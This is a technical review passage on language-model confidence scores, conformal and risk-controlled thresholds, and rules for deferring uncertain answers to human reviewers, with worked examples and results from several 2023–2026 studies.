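DINCO averages the corrected score with agreement among sampled answers, because writing answers and judging them give different information. The answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to write was also the one it rated highest on only 592 of 1,000 trivia questions. The table compares the scores on trivia, SimpleQA and individual claims in biographies, with P(True) as the raw confidence.

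| Score | Trivia, Qwen3-8B: ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA, GPT-4.1: ECE | AUROC | Biographies, Qwen3-8B: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.433 | 0.625 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.162 | 0.771 |
| Corrected confidence | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 | 0.191 | 0.681 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.076 | 0.767 |

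DINCO had the lowest ECE in all three tests, but it was clearly the best at ranking answers only on trivia. On biographies, it ranked claims no better than agreement did. On SimpleQA, the plain probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.800, slightly above DINCO's, but an ECE of 0.263. On such questions, an operator who can grade some answers and use them to set a threshold may therefore gain little from DINCO. It would be more useful to an operator who has to treat the confidence as the probability that an answer is correct.

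DINCO also depends on access to token probabilities. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only GPT-4.1's text, its AUROC on SimpleQA fell to 0.605, below the 0.750 for agreement. With full access, DINCO took about a third more computation than agreement among ten samples. On trivia, agreement gave worse calibration than DINCO even with 100 samples.

### When every candidate is wrong

A list that a model writes itself may not contain a right answer. If the model gives the right answer 20% of the time, four samples will all miss it 41% of the time. At 5%, they will all miss it 81% of the time. Some statistical procedures can limit how often this happens, but when the list lacks a right answer, no method of choosing among the candidates will find one, so the system can only detect the problem and defer.

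When a model must choose among lettered candidates, its choice doesn't show whether all of them are poor. Sending the candidates to a typed decision model would have the same problem. Adding "none of the above" helps only if the model can detect that the candidates are poor.

DINCO handles such lists through the 1 in its denominator. Suppose a model gives three wrong candidates confidences of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. Dividing by their total of 0.2 would raise the first to 0.5 because the others were even less plausible. The formula divides by 1 instead, so the score stays at 0.10 and the system defers. But a model asked for the capital of Australia may give "Sydney" a confidence of 0.95 and every alternative almost nothing. The score then stays at 0.95, and the system releases the wrong answer.

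The oracle experiment suggests how much a supplied list can add. In 44% to 64% of cases, depending on the oracle, none of the 20 sampled answers named the secret word, so a list made from them would have contained only wrong answers. When Torrielli and colleagues supplied the 20 possible words, the oracles picked the right one in 23% to 30% of these cases.

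## Choosing a threshold with a known error rate

Suppose an operator grades a model's answers to a few hundred test cases and finds a confidence threshold at which only 5% of the answers above it were wrong. The error rate on new cases may well be higher, because those cases may be harder or because the 5% figure may be partly due to chance. Choosing the threshold that did best on the test cases makes a chance result more likely. Statistical methods can account for chance and for the search among thresholds, but most assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the test cases.

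### Conformal prediction with nine questions

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. Suppose an operator accepts a miss rate of 20% and has nine marked multiple-choice questions, which serve as the calibration set. For each question, the operator takes one minus the probability that the model gave the right option, and sorts the results:

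$$0.02,\;0.05,\;0.08,\;0.10,\;0.15,\;0.22,\;0.35,\;0.60,\;0.85.$$

With $n$ questions and a miss rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the value at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. Here the cut-off is the eighth value, 0.60, so the set for a new question includes every option with a probability of at least 0.40. If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.85, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, the set has one member and the system can answer. If the probabilities are 0.48, 0.42, 0.07 and 0.03, the set has two members and the system can defer.

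If the new question comes from the same source as the nine calibration questions, its value is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order, so it has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth calibration value. This requires only that the ten questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though the sets may then be large.

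The 80% is an average over new questions and over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With nine calibration questions, about one calibration set in five produces sets of options that include the right one less than 70% of the time. With 999, the true rate is almost always within 3 percentage points of 80%.

This guarantee does not limit selective risk. If half of all questions get a one-option set and all the misses fall on those questions, 40% of the released answers will be wrong.

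### Risk control for a threshold

Risk control limits the error rate of the released answers directly. Suppose the operator has 200 marked answers and wants a selective risk of at most 10%. For each threshold, the operator counts the $n$ released answers and the $k$ errors among them, and finds the error rate $R$ at which so few errors would have only a 5% chance:

$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(n,R)\le k]=0.05.$$

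This $R$ is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. The last column of the table uses 5%/3 instead of 5% to account for trying three thresholds.

| Threshold | Released | Wrong | Observed risk | Upper bound | Upper bound, corrected for three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 8.9% | 10.5% |
| 0.80 | 150 | 12 | 8.0% | 12.6% | 14.1% |

Going by the observed risk, the operator would choose 0.80. The corrected bound allows only 0.95, which cuts coverage from 75% to 30%.

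*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses a less conservative procedure that tests the thresholds from strictest to loosest, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. It can choose a threshold whose true risk exceeds the target only if the first such threshold passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. In the example, it would choose 0.90, with 50% coverage.

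Either way, the operator can be 95% confident that the true selective risk is no more than 10%. That risk is an average over all released answers, so it can be higher for some kinds of question. Even if the model makes no errors, the operator needs 29 released answers to show at that confidence level that the risk is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%.

Sometimes the target forces heavy deferral however good the confidence score is. Suppose a model gets a share $\mu$ of all cases wrong and the target is $\alpha$. At best, every withheld answer is a wrong one. Withholding a share $a$ then leaves $\mu-a$ errors among $1-a$ answers, so

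$$\frac{\mu-a}{1-a}\le\alpha\quad\text{requires}\quad a\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

In the ten-answer example at the start, with 40% errors and a target of 20%, the system must withhold at least 25% of its answers. It had to withhold 40% in that example because its score ranked the answers imperfectly.

Kotte applied this limit to small and medium-sized open models. On Natural Questions, their average error rate was 80.4%, so they would have to abstain on at least 78.2% of questions to meet a 10% target. On trivia questions, they would have to abstain on at least 37.9%. These figures are based on exact-match marking, so some of the errors were probably correct answers worded differently. Even with a 40% target, Kotte's methods found a valid threshold in only 13% of the question-answering tests.

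### Certified deferral with listed options

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) applied the Clopper–Pearson method to the stated confidence of eleven open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. Shen used 200 calibration questions per test for each model and corrected for the number of thresholds tried.

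With a 20% risk limit, only three of the 22 combinations of model and test received a threshold:

| Model and test | Accuracy on all questions | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 91.8% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 87.9% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

Deferral contributed little to the two ARC-Challenge results, since both models could have answered every question without exceeding the error limit. TruthfulQA was the only benchmark where the threshold was needed to bring the error rate within the limit.

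No combination received a threshold at 10% risk, although Qwen2.5-14B got only 8.2% of the ARC-Challenge test questions wrong. The calibration set was too small. With a typical count of about 20 candidate thresholds, the corrected bound allows at most eight errors in 200 answers, and this model would make about 16 on average. Showing that its risk was below 10% would take roughly 2,000 marked questions.

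Shen also proved a limit on temperature scaling of stated confidence. If a confidence is above 0.5, its log-odds are positive, and dividing them by a constant keeps them positive, so the rescaled confidence remains above 0.5. A model that always states more than 0.5 but is right less than half the time must therefore have

$$\text{ECE}>0.5-\text{accuracy}.$$

Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, so temperature scaling could not reduce its expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.276. The best temperature gave an ECE of 0.283. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the log-odds, reduced ECE to 0.060. Like other rescaling methods, it did not change the ranking of answers by confidence.

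A certificate is also unreliable if the calibration questions are flawed. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the right option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing.

### Selective generation: entailment in place of exact match

The same binomial bound works for free text if someone can mark the answers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, count an answer as right if it entails the reference answer. Their first algorithm uses this bound to choose a threshold from human judgements of entailment only.

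Human marking is expensive, so a second algorithm also uses unmarked answers. An entailment model marks them, and the algorithm allows for that model's mistakes with an identity:

$$\text{true error rate}=\text{rejected}+\text{wrong but accepted}-\text{right but rejected}.$$

The algorithm uses the unmarked answers to estimate the share of released answers that the entailment model rejects. It uses the human-marked answers to estimate the shares that the model wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects. Each estimate includes a safety margin. If the model rejects at most 15% of released answers, wrongly accepts at most 4% and wrongly rejects at least 1%, the true error rate is at most 18%. If the algorithm cannot reach the operator's target, it reports the lowest error rate it can guarantee.

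Lee and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions with two older models, aiming to keep selective risk at or below 25% with 98% confidence. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 73.3% of the questions with a selective risk of 15.9%, and Alpaca-7B answered 31.7% with a risk of 6.9%. Both risks were well below the target, so a tighter bound would have allowed more answers. When answers were graded by exact match, the method could not guarantee a risk of 25% or less for either model.

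A threshold on the answer's probability alone could not meet the guarantee for either model, but a threshold on agreement among samples could. The full algorithm chooses between the two scores or combines them, so the operator did not have to know in advance which would work. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, its coverage was slightly below the 77.7% achieved with agreement alone.

The guarantee depends on which answers the markers accept as correct. One reference answer gave a film's release date as 25 December 2008, and the markers accepted a reply that gave only the year. An operator who needs the exact date would have to mark such answers as wrong and calibrate again.

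### SAFER: sampling until a right answer is likely

A conformal set for a multiple-choice question can always include the right option, if necessary by including every option. A set of sampled answers may never contain a right one, however many samples the model produces. Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, deal with this in two stages:

1. Choose the number of samples. For each number up to a fixed maximum, count the calibration questions for which that many samples include no right answer, and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound on this miss rate. Use the smallest number whose bound is at most $\alpha$. If even the maximum is not enough, abstain.
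2. Filter the samples. Keep only calibration questions with at least one right sample, and set a limit on how improbable a sampled answer may be. With $N'$ such questions, the limit may remove every right answer from $m$ of them only if $(m+1)/(N'+1)\le\beta$. With 99 questions and $\beta=0.10$, $m$ can be at most nine.

The first stage abstains on the whole task at that risk level rather than deferring individual new questions, because the system cannot identify which questions have no correct answer among the samples.

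The combined miss rate should be at most

$$1-(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)=\alpha+\beta-\alpha\beta.$$

For $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.10$, the limit on the miss rate is 14.5%. On trivia questions, Llama-3.1-8B had an average miss rate of 13.2%, and filtering reduced the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5. The other four models also stayed within the limit on average. An earlier method, which assumed that sampling would always find a right answer, had a miss rate above 6% with one model when the limit was 3%.

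The paper states that the combined limit holds with 95% confidence over calibration sets, but its proof shows that the filtering stage's guarantee holds only on average. The 13.2% figure had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points across random splits of the data, so it probably exceeded 14.5% on some splits.

More importantly for deferral, the method guarantees only that at least one answer in the set is right, so a user who receives five or six candidates still has to choose one. The method could shorten the list a reviewer reads, but it does not provide an error rate for answers released without review.

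### KnowNo: asking when more than one action remains

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, an early system that uses conformal sets to decide when a robot should ask for help. A language model writes several candidate actions and then gives each a probability, which turns free text into a multiple-choice question. If only one candidate is in the conformal set, the robot carries it out, and if several are, it asks a person. For example, a robot told to fetch "the cup" from a table with two cups should ask which one.

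The conformal guarantee is more useful in KnowNo than in SAFER because the robot can ask a person for help. If the set contains the right action, either the robot takes it or the person can choose it, so the guarantee covers the tasks they complete together. In simulations and on real robots, KnowNo met the completion rates its users chose, with 10% to 24% less human help than the methods it was compared with. The guarantee holds only if the person helps faithfully whenever the robot asks, and it doesn't cover errors in the robot's perception or movement.

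### Withholding or generalising single claims

Deferring a whole answer makes less sense when the answer is long. In one set of tests, model-written biographies contained 48 factual claims on average. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a system that withheld every biography containing an error would withhold about 91% of biographies of that length.

A system can instead remove the claims it is least confident about. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposes Selective Abstraction, which makes these claims less specific and removes them only if that fails. The model splits its answer into single claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below the threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions, such as "born in Warsaw", "born in Poland" and "born in Europe", and gives each a confidence. The system keeps the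 most specific version that meets the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. The model then rewrites the remaining claims as continuous text.

Coverage here means the share of the original information that the new text keeps. The information in a claim depends on how many things of the same kind it fits. If $E$ is the set of all people and $E_c$ the people who fit claim $c$, then

$$I(c)=1-\frac{\log|E_c|}{\log|E|}.$$

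Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore provides 0.39 of the information needed to identify one person on the list, and "born in England" provides 0.28. Replacing "born in London" with "born in England" keeps about 70% of the claim's information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

Goren and colleagues compared this method with deletion on six open models, using 36 requests for biographies and 76 other questions that call for long answers. An automatic checker searched Wikipedia for each claim and counted it as wrong if it found no support. AURC fell for every model on both sets, by an average of 17.4% on biographies and 13.8% on the other questions. The largest drop, from 0.613 to 0.443, was for gpt-oss-120b on biographies. Part of the gain may come from how risk is measured, since a vague true claim counts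 as much as a precise one.

Asking a model to revise its answer by removing or generalising uncertain claims gave a risk about 12 percentage points higher than Selective Abstraction at equal coverage. Adding a numerical threshold to the prompt had no consistent effect.

Very strict thresholds can leave little worth reading. In one biography by a small Qwen model, 58.7% of the claims were unsupported. A threshold of 99% reduced this to 17.7% but kept only 27.5% of the information. Another biography, of a film director, ended with the statement that he "was an older adult" at the end of his life.

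The choice of confidence score again made a large difference. For gpt-oss-120b's biographical claims, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and average log-probability had one of 0.69. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.35, so it usually ranked false claims above true ones.

To choose a threshold for a target risk, the operator starts by finding, for each calibration claim, the lowest threshold at which that claim is correct. This is zero for a claim that was already correct. Suppose nine claims have the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.98. For a target of 20%, the operator uses the eighth value, 0.90, as in the conformal example. Averaged over 600 runs on each set of questions, the risk was close to the target, though single runs varied.

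The proof assumes that claims are exchangeable, but claims from one biography tend to be right or wrong together. Each calibration set contained about 11 biographies, or roughly 500 claims, which give less information than 500 unrelated claims would, so the theorem's margin of error is probably too narrow. The theorem also limits errors as a share of all the original claims, so the error rate among the claims left in the text can exceed that limit if the system drops many.

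### When the cases or the prompt change

A threshold guaranteed to limit risk on one kind of question can allow much higher risk on another. Shen took thresholds that kept five models within 20% risk on ARC-Challenge and applied them to TruthfulQA, where all five models exceeded the limit by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Kotte moved thresholds between datasets on which the model's overall error rate was above the target, and the risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each graded answer did not prevent this.

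Changing the prompt can also push the risk above the chosen limit. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with a 10% risk limit, then changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning. With the old threshold, the risk was 20.3%. Recalibrating the threshold on the new prompt lowered the risk to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Rewording the original prompt more formally did not cause this problem.

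Fresh calibration sometimes needs only a few marked cases. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from one multiple-choice test to another, 25 marked questions from the new test were too few to set a threshold, since the minimum is 29. With 50, the model could answer 27.7% of the questions, and with 500 it could answer 70.4%.

Finding a threshold was harder for free text. When Salem and colleagues moved the three models they tested from Natural Questions to trivia, no method found a threshold that allowed any answers. They attribute this to differences between the datasets. But calibrating on 500 trivia questions alone also failed, so the models' accuracy or confidence scores on trivia must have been part of the problem.

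An operator may not notice such changes, because reviewers see only the deferred cases. Grading a random sample of the released answers would let the operator measure selective risk and set a new threshold.

### Guarantees for subgroups

A guarantee on the average error rate can hold even when the error rate on one kind of case is high, and it can fail when that kind becomes more common. Salem and colleagues calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested it on a mixture in which half were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded its 10% risk limit in 47% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, neither model exceeded the limit in any trial.

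They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

Separate thresholds do not guarantee that every group meets the limit at once. With 20 groups and 95% confidence for each, one would fail on average. Salem and colleagues therefore divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among the groups. They also arrange the groups in a hierarchy. A case that fails its own group's threshold can still pass a broader group's threshold, which is calibrated on the cases that the narrower groups left unanswered.

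On science questions with an unchanged mixture, this kept the two stronger models' risk within the 10% limit in all 500 trials, but it greatly reduced coverage. Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 84.9% with a single threshold to 47.8%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 69.5% to 47.5%. Qwen3-4B's risk was 1.8%, far below the limit.

Even when the mixture did not change, the single threshold exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, although the method aimed for at most 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to small calibration sets. Another likely cause is that the procedure picked the loosest passing threshold out of 100 without correcting for the number tried.

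### Errors in the marks

All these methods treat the calibration marks as correct. Random marking errors mostly make a system too cautious, because most confident answers are right and so most of the errors mark a right answer as wrong. When Salem and colleagues reversed 5% of the marks at random, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and reversing 10% reduced it to 8.5%. The true risk also fell.

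A grader that is too lenient makes the risk look lower than it is. If it accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects no right ones, a true risk of 10% is measured as 6%. Adding more calibration answers would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

An operator can instead calibrate the language model that grades the answers. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies risk control to this judge, using human grades to set an uncertainty threshold that limits the error rate among its verdicts. When the judge's uncertainty exceeds the threshold, it searches the web for evidence, and if its uncertainty is still too high, it passes the case to a person.

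The two error rates then have to be combined. Suppose the judge marks 5% of a system's released answers as wrong and mislabels at most 3% of them. The true risk is then at most 8%. But if the 3% applies to all answers and the system releases only half, the judge's mistakes could all fall in the released half. They would then affect 6% of released answers, so the true risk could be as high as 11%.

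## Handing the case to a person

A threshold can limit the error rate among the answers a model releases, but somebody still has to decide the cases it withholds. Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every handover, a simplification that is reasonable only if the reviewer is about equally reliable on every case.

### When the reviewer can also be wrong

Let $p$ be the chance that the model's answer to a case is right, and $q$ the chance that the reviewer's answer would be right. If an error costs $W$ and a review costs $r$ in time, deferring is the cheaper course when

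$$r+W(1-q)<W(1-p),\quad\text{that is, when } q-p>\frac{r}{W}.$$

If an error costs 10 and a review costs 1, deferring lowers the expected cost only when the reviewer's chance of being right is more than 10 percentage points above the model's. If the reviewer is always right ($q = 1$), deferring lowers the expected cost when the model's chance of being right is below 0.9, which is Chow's threshold.

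The two rules differ most when the same cases are hard for both the model and the person. Suppose a clinic receives 100 discharge letters. Most are clear, some use unusual abbreviations that an experienced clerk recognises, and some leave out the diagnosis, so both the model and the clerk have to guess. The last two columns give the expected cost per letter.

| Letters | Number | Model right | Clerk right | Cost if the model answers | Cost if the clerk answers |
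|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 97% | 98% | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Unusual abbreviations | 25 | 70% | 95% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Diagnosis missing | 15 | 45% | 50% | 5.5 | 6.0 |

Deferring only the letters with abbreviations gives the lowest total cost, 138, compared with 175.5 if the model answers everything. A confidence threshold of 0.9 also defers the letters with no diagnosis, which raises the total to 145.5.

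The difference is larger when the clerk is busy. If the clerk has time for only 15 letters and the system sends the least confident ones first, all 15 will be letters with no diagnosis. The total cost is then 183, which is worse than no review at all. Sending 15 of the letters with abbreviations would have brought it down to 153. No threshold on the model's confidence can pick these letters out, because their confidence lies between that of the other two groups. The operator also needs an estimate of $q$. (The letters with no diagnosis should really go back to the doctor who wrote them.)

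When the task is to judge free text, $q$ can be low. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used six datasets in which several people had scored the same essays, dialogues or long answers on graded scales. One rater's score matched the rounded average of the others' only 51% to 73% of the time across the datasets. An operator who sends such a judgement to one person can't assume the reply is correct.

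### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold takes no account of who will review the case. Learning to defer trains the handover rule on the reviewer's record as well, using cases for which both the right answer and the person's answer are available. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version. A classifier picks one of $K$ labels, and a second component decides whether to use that label or ask the expert. If $y$ is the right label and $m$ is the expert's, the system makes the fewest errors by deferring when

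$$\Pr(m=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_{k}\Pr(y=k\mid x).$$

This is the cost rule above with $r=0$, so that only errors count.

To learn the rule, a network scores each of the $K$ labels and one extra option, "defer". On every training case, the loss function raises the score of the right label. If the expert got the case right, it also raises the score of "defer". After training, the system defers whenever "defer" has the highest score. It can therefore learn, for example, that a radiologist is good at spotting fractures, without anyone estimating $q$ separately.

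This design suits tasks with a fixed set of labels. Free text has no list of $K$ answers to score, and someone has to mark both the model's answer and the expert's, because two correct answers may be worded differently. Training also requires an expert to answer many cases the model could have handled, and writing a paragraph takes much longer than choosing a label.

Even when they have labels, researchers usually simulate the expert. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) instead used radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, covering 14 possible findings, in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*. An AI tool was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists 91.9%, and radiologists who could see the tool's output 92.3%. Standard learning to defer, which chose between the tool and an unaided radiologist, only matched the tool's 92.0%. Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted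 the small dataset.

They then added a third choice, a radiologist who sees the tool's output. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system deferred 38.2% of the cases. A version given only the finding in question, and nothing about the image, did just as well, so the gain seems to come from learning which reader is best at which finding. But different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled their readings into one, and the result doesn't describe any single reviewer. On two larger datasets, standard learning to defer did beat the tool and the radiologists, and the version with guided readings was again the best. In those tests, however, the tool's answers and the guided readings were simulated.

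Some work on deferral covers answers that a model composes itself. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes mathematics problems with free-form answers and measures confidence by agreement among sampled answers. The deferral rule uses only this confidence score, not the text of the answers, so it doesn't need a list of labels. However, the method works only for answers short enough to compare, and it assumes that the expert is always right.

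### What the reviewer sees

A language model can also write guidance for the reviewer. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, call this guided deferral. Their model reads a medical report, estimates the probability that the patient has a given disorder, and writes the best reason for and the best reason against that diagnosis. One spinal scan report described a narrowing that pressed on a nerve root but never named the condition. The model set out both points and gave a probability of 60%.

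The system defers the cases with probabilities closest to 50% and passes the written reasons to the clinician. The probability can come from the model's text, from a probe, or from the average of the two. The decision is still yes or no, and the free text helps the clinician review the case.

Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, warn that experts may anchor on a machine's decisions and rely on them too much, while getting no help with the cases it defers. They propose that the machine give written guidance on every case and leave every decision to the person. This removes the machine decision that experts could anchor on, but it also gives up the time saved by automation.

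In the X-ray data, seeing the tool's output raised the radiologists' average accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, and it helped with some findings but not others. An operator who plans to show reviewers the model's answer or its confidence should therefore measure $q$ with that information shown, because the figure for an unaided reviewer may be too high or too low.

The length of the answer affects the other side of the rule, the time needed for review. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) had people judge whether short police reports mentioned particular facts, such as a driver falling asleep. The median judgement took 7.4 seconds. At one minute per claim, a model-written biography with 48 factual claims would take 48 minutes to check, almost 400 times as long. Deferring the whole text is then worthwhile only if errors are very harmful. Sending the reviewer only the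 doubtful claims would take much less time, provided the model's confidence can identify them.

### Tired reviewers and long queues

A reviewer's accuracy can change within a day. In a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, cited by Mou and colleagues, specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in an image-labelling dataset who passed its attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

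Changes of this size shift the cut-off in the cost rule. If $r/W$ is 0.1 and a reviewer is right 95% of the time, the system should defer cases where the model's chance of being right is below 0.85. If the reviewer's accuracy falls to 84%, the cut-off falls to 0.74.

Mou and colleagues adapt learning to defer by adding a network that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right. Their method did better than standard learning to defer in tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts were simulated, though for one task the researchers took the changes in accuracy from real annotators. Using the method in practice requires someone to check the expert's answers, because the system needs a record of which ones were wrong.

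The penalty for deferring also grows as cases pile up. Suppose each review takes ten minutes and each minute of waiting adds 0.02 to the penalty. With an empty queue, the penalty is 1, and the threshold is 0.9 if the reviewer never errs. With ten cases waiting, the delay adds 2, so the penalty rises to 3 and the threshold falls to 0.7. Saketos and colleagues prove that the best policy uses a threshold that depends on the length of the queue and the time remaining. Their calculation also includes the delay each deferred case causes for later ones.

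The system gets feedback on the model's answers only when it defers them to a reviewer. If the first few reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be wrong, the system keeps deferring such answers and soon gets a better estimate of the model's accuracy. If they happen to be right, it may start releasing every answer at that level and never correct an estimate that was too high. The proposed algorithm therefore uses a low estimate at each level until enough reviews have come in, which leads to more deferrals at the start.

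### Do models act on their confidence?

An operator could let the model decide when to decline or call for a person. This is safe only if the model declines when its confidence is low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. They asked each model 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each and recorded the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

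Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. Its effect was roughly ten times as large as those of the alternative explanations the researchers tested, such as the subject of the question. Stated confidence also helped predict abstention, though it was worse than the option probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

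To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activations. They took 25 questions on which Gemma's confidence in its answer was much higher than its confidence in abstaining and 25 on which it was only slightly higher, all answered correctly, and computed the difference in average activations between the two sets. Adding this difference to Gemma's activations on new questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. In a statistical analysis, a shift in confidence between the options explained most of the effect, and a change in how Gemma used its confidence explained less. However, because the researchers chose the questions by comparing confidence in answering with confidence in abstaining, the signal they added may have contained a direct preference for answering as well as confidence that the answer was right.

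A model that uses its confidence may still apply the wrong threshold. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured the thresholds of eight models on decisions that people had already made. The tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. A fifth task, used as an extra check, was about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident.

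Each prompt included a fact about how predictable the case was, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a person. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

If labour costs $c_\ell$ per escalation, an error costs $c_w$ and the person is always right, the best threshold is $1-c_\ell/c_w$, as in Chow's rule. Turning this around gives the cost ratio for which each model's threshold would be correct:

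| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | An error would have to cost this many times as much as a review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no ratio fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no ratio fits |

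Replacing GPT-5 nano with GPT-5 mini would make a system much less cautious, even if the operator changed no instructions. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size. For the last two models, the fitted line stayed above 50% even for perfectly predictable cases.

When the prompts left out the fact about predictability, the escalation rates reflected the models' estimates of their accuracy. Average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5 mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 on some comments. Mixtral 8x7B was the most overconfident model and also one of the most inclined to escalate, so an operator has to measure both overconfidence and the tendency to escalate.

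DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

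Costs alone hardly affected Qwen, but costs and reasoning together helped both models. Fine-tuning Qwen on worked examples of the calculation worked even better. The fine-tuned model made the right choice almost every time, including on the film task, which was not in its training data.

That result depended on the prompt stating how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without this information, the fine-tuned model made up an accuracy figure and was right about 84% of the time. It had learned to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own chance of being right. An operator with a good confidence score can apply the rule in a line of code, so the estimate is harder to supply.

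### How much review a target requires

Operators often want to know how many cases people will have to read. Rafe and Das worked this out for police reports of Texas road crashes. They used Jev, the typed decision model, to answer 27 questions about each of 195,857 reports, for a total of $30.22. People then labelled a sample of 400 reports, giving 2,416 usable judgements on 16 factors that a report might mention.

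Rafe and Das calculated what share of the reports Jev flagged a person would have to read so that at least 90% of the flags accepted without review were correct. Ordinary selective risk is not much use here because most factors are rare. Only 1% of reports mention wrong-way driving, so a model that never flagged it would have an error rate of 1% with no review at all. In the table, precision is the share of flags that are correct. Recall is the share Jev flagged of the reports that mention the factor.

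| Factor | Precision | Recall | Flagged reports to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 factors together | 90% | 91% | 0.8% |
| Alcohol | 88% | 100% | 5% |
| Medical episode | 78% | 91% | 14% |
| No seat belt | 29% | 100% | 64% |
| Intentional act | 33% | 100% | 68% |
| Wrong-way driving | 42% | 68% | 72% |
| Vehicle defect | 96% | 54% | 0% |

The overall figure of 0.8% is low because common factors dominate it and Jev's flags were already about 90% correct. An agency that relied on this figure would accept many false reports of wrong-way driving. To meet the target for that factor alone, people would have to read about 5,700 reports a year. The figures for seat belts and intentional acts are very uncertain because the sample contained only five positive examples of each.

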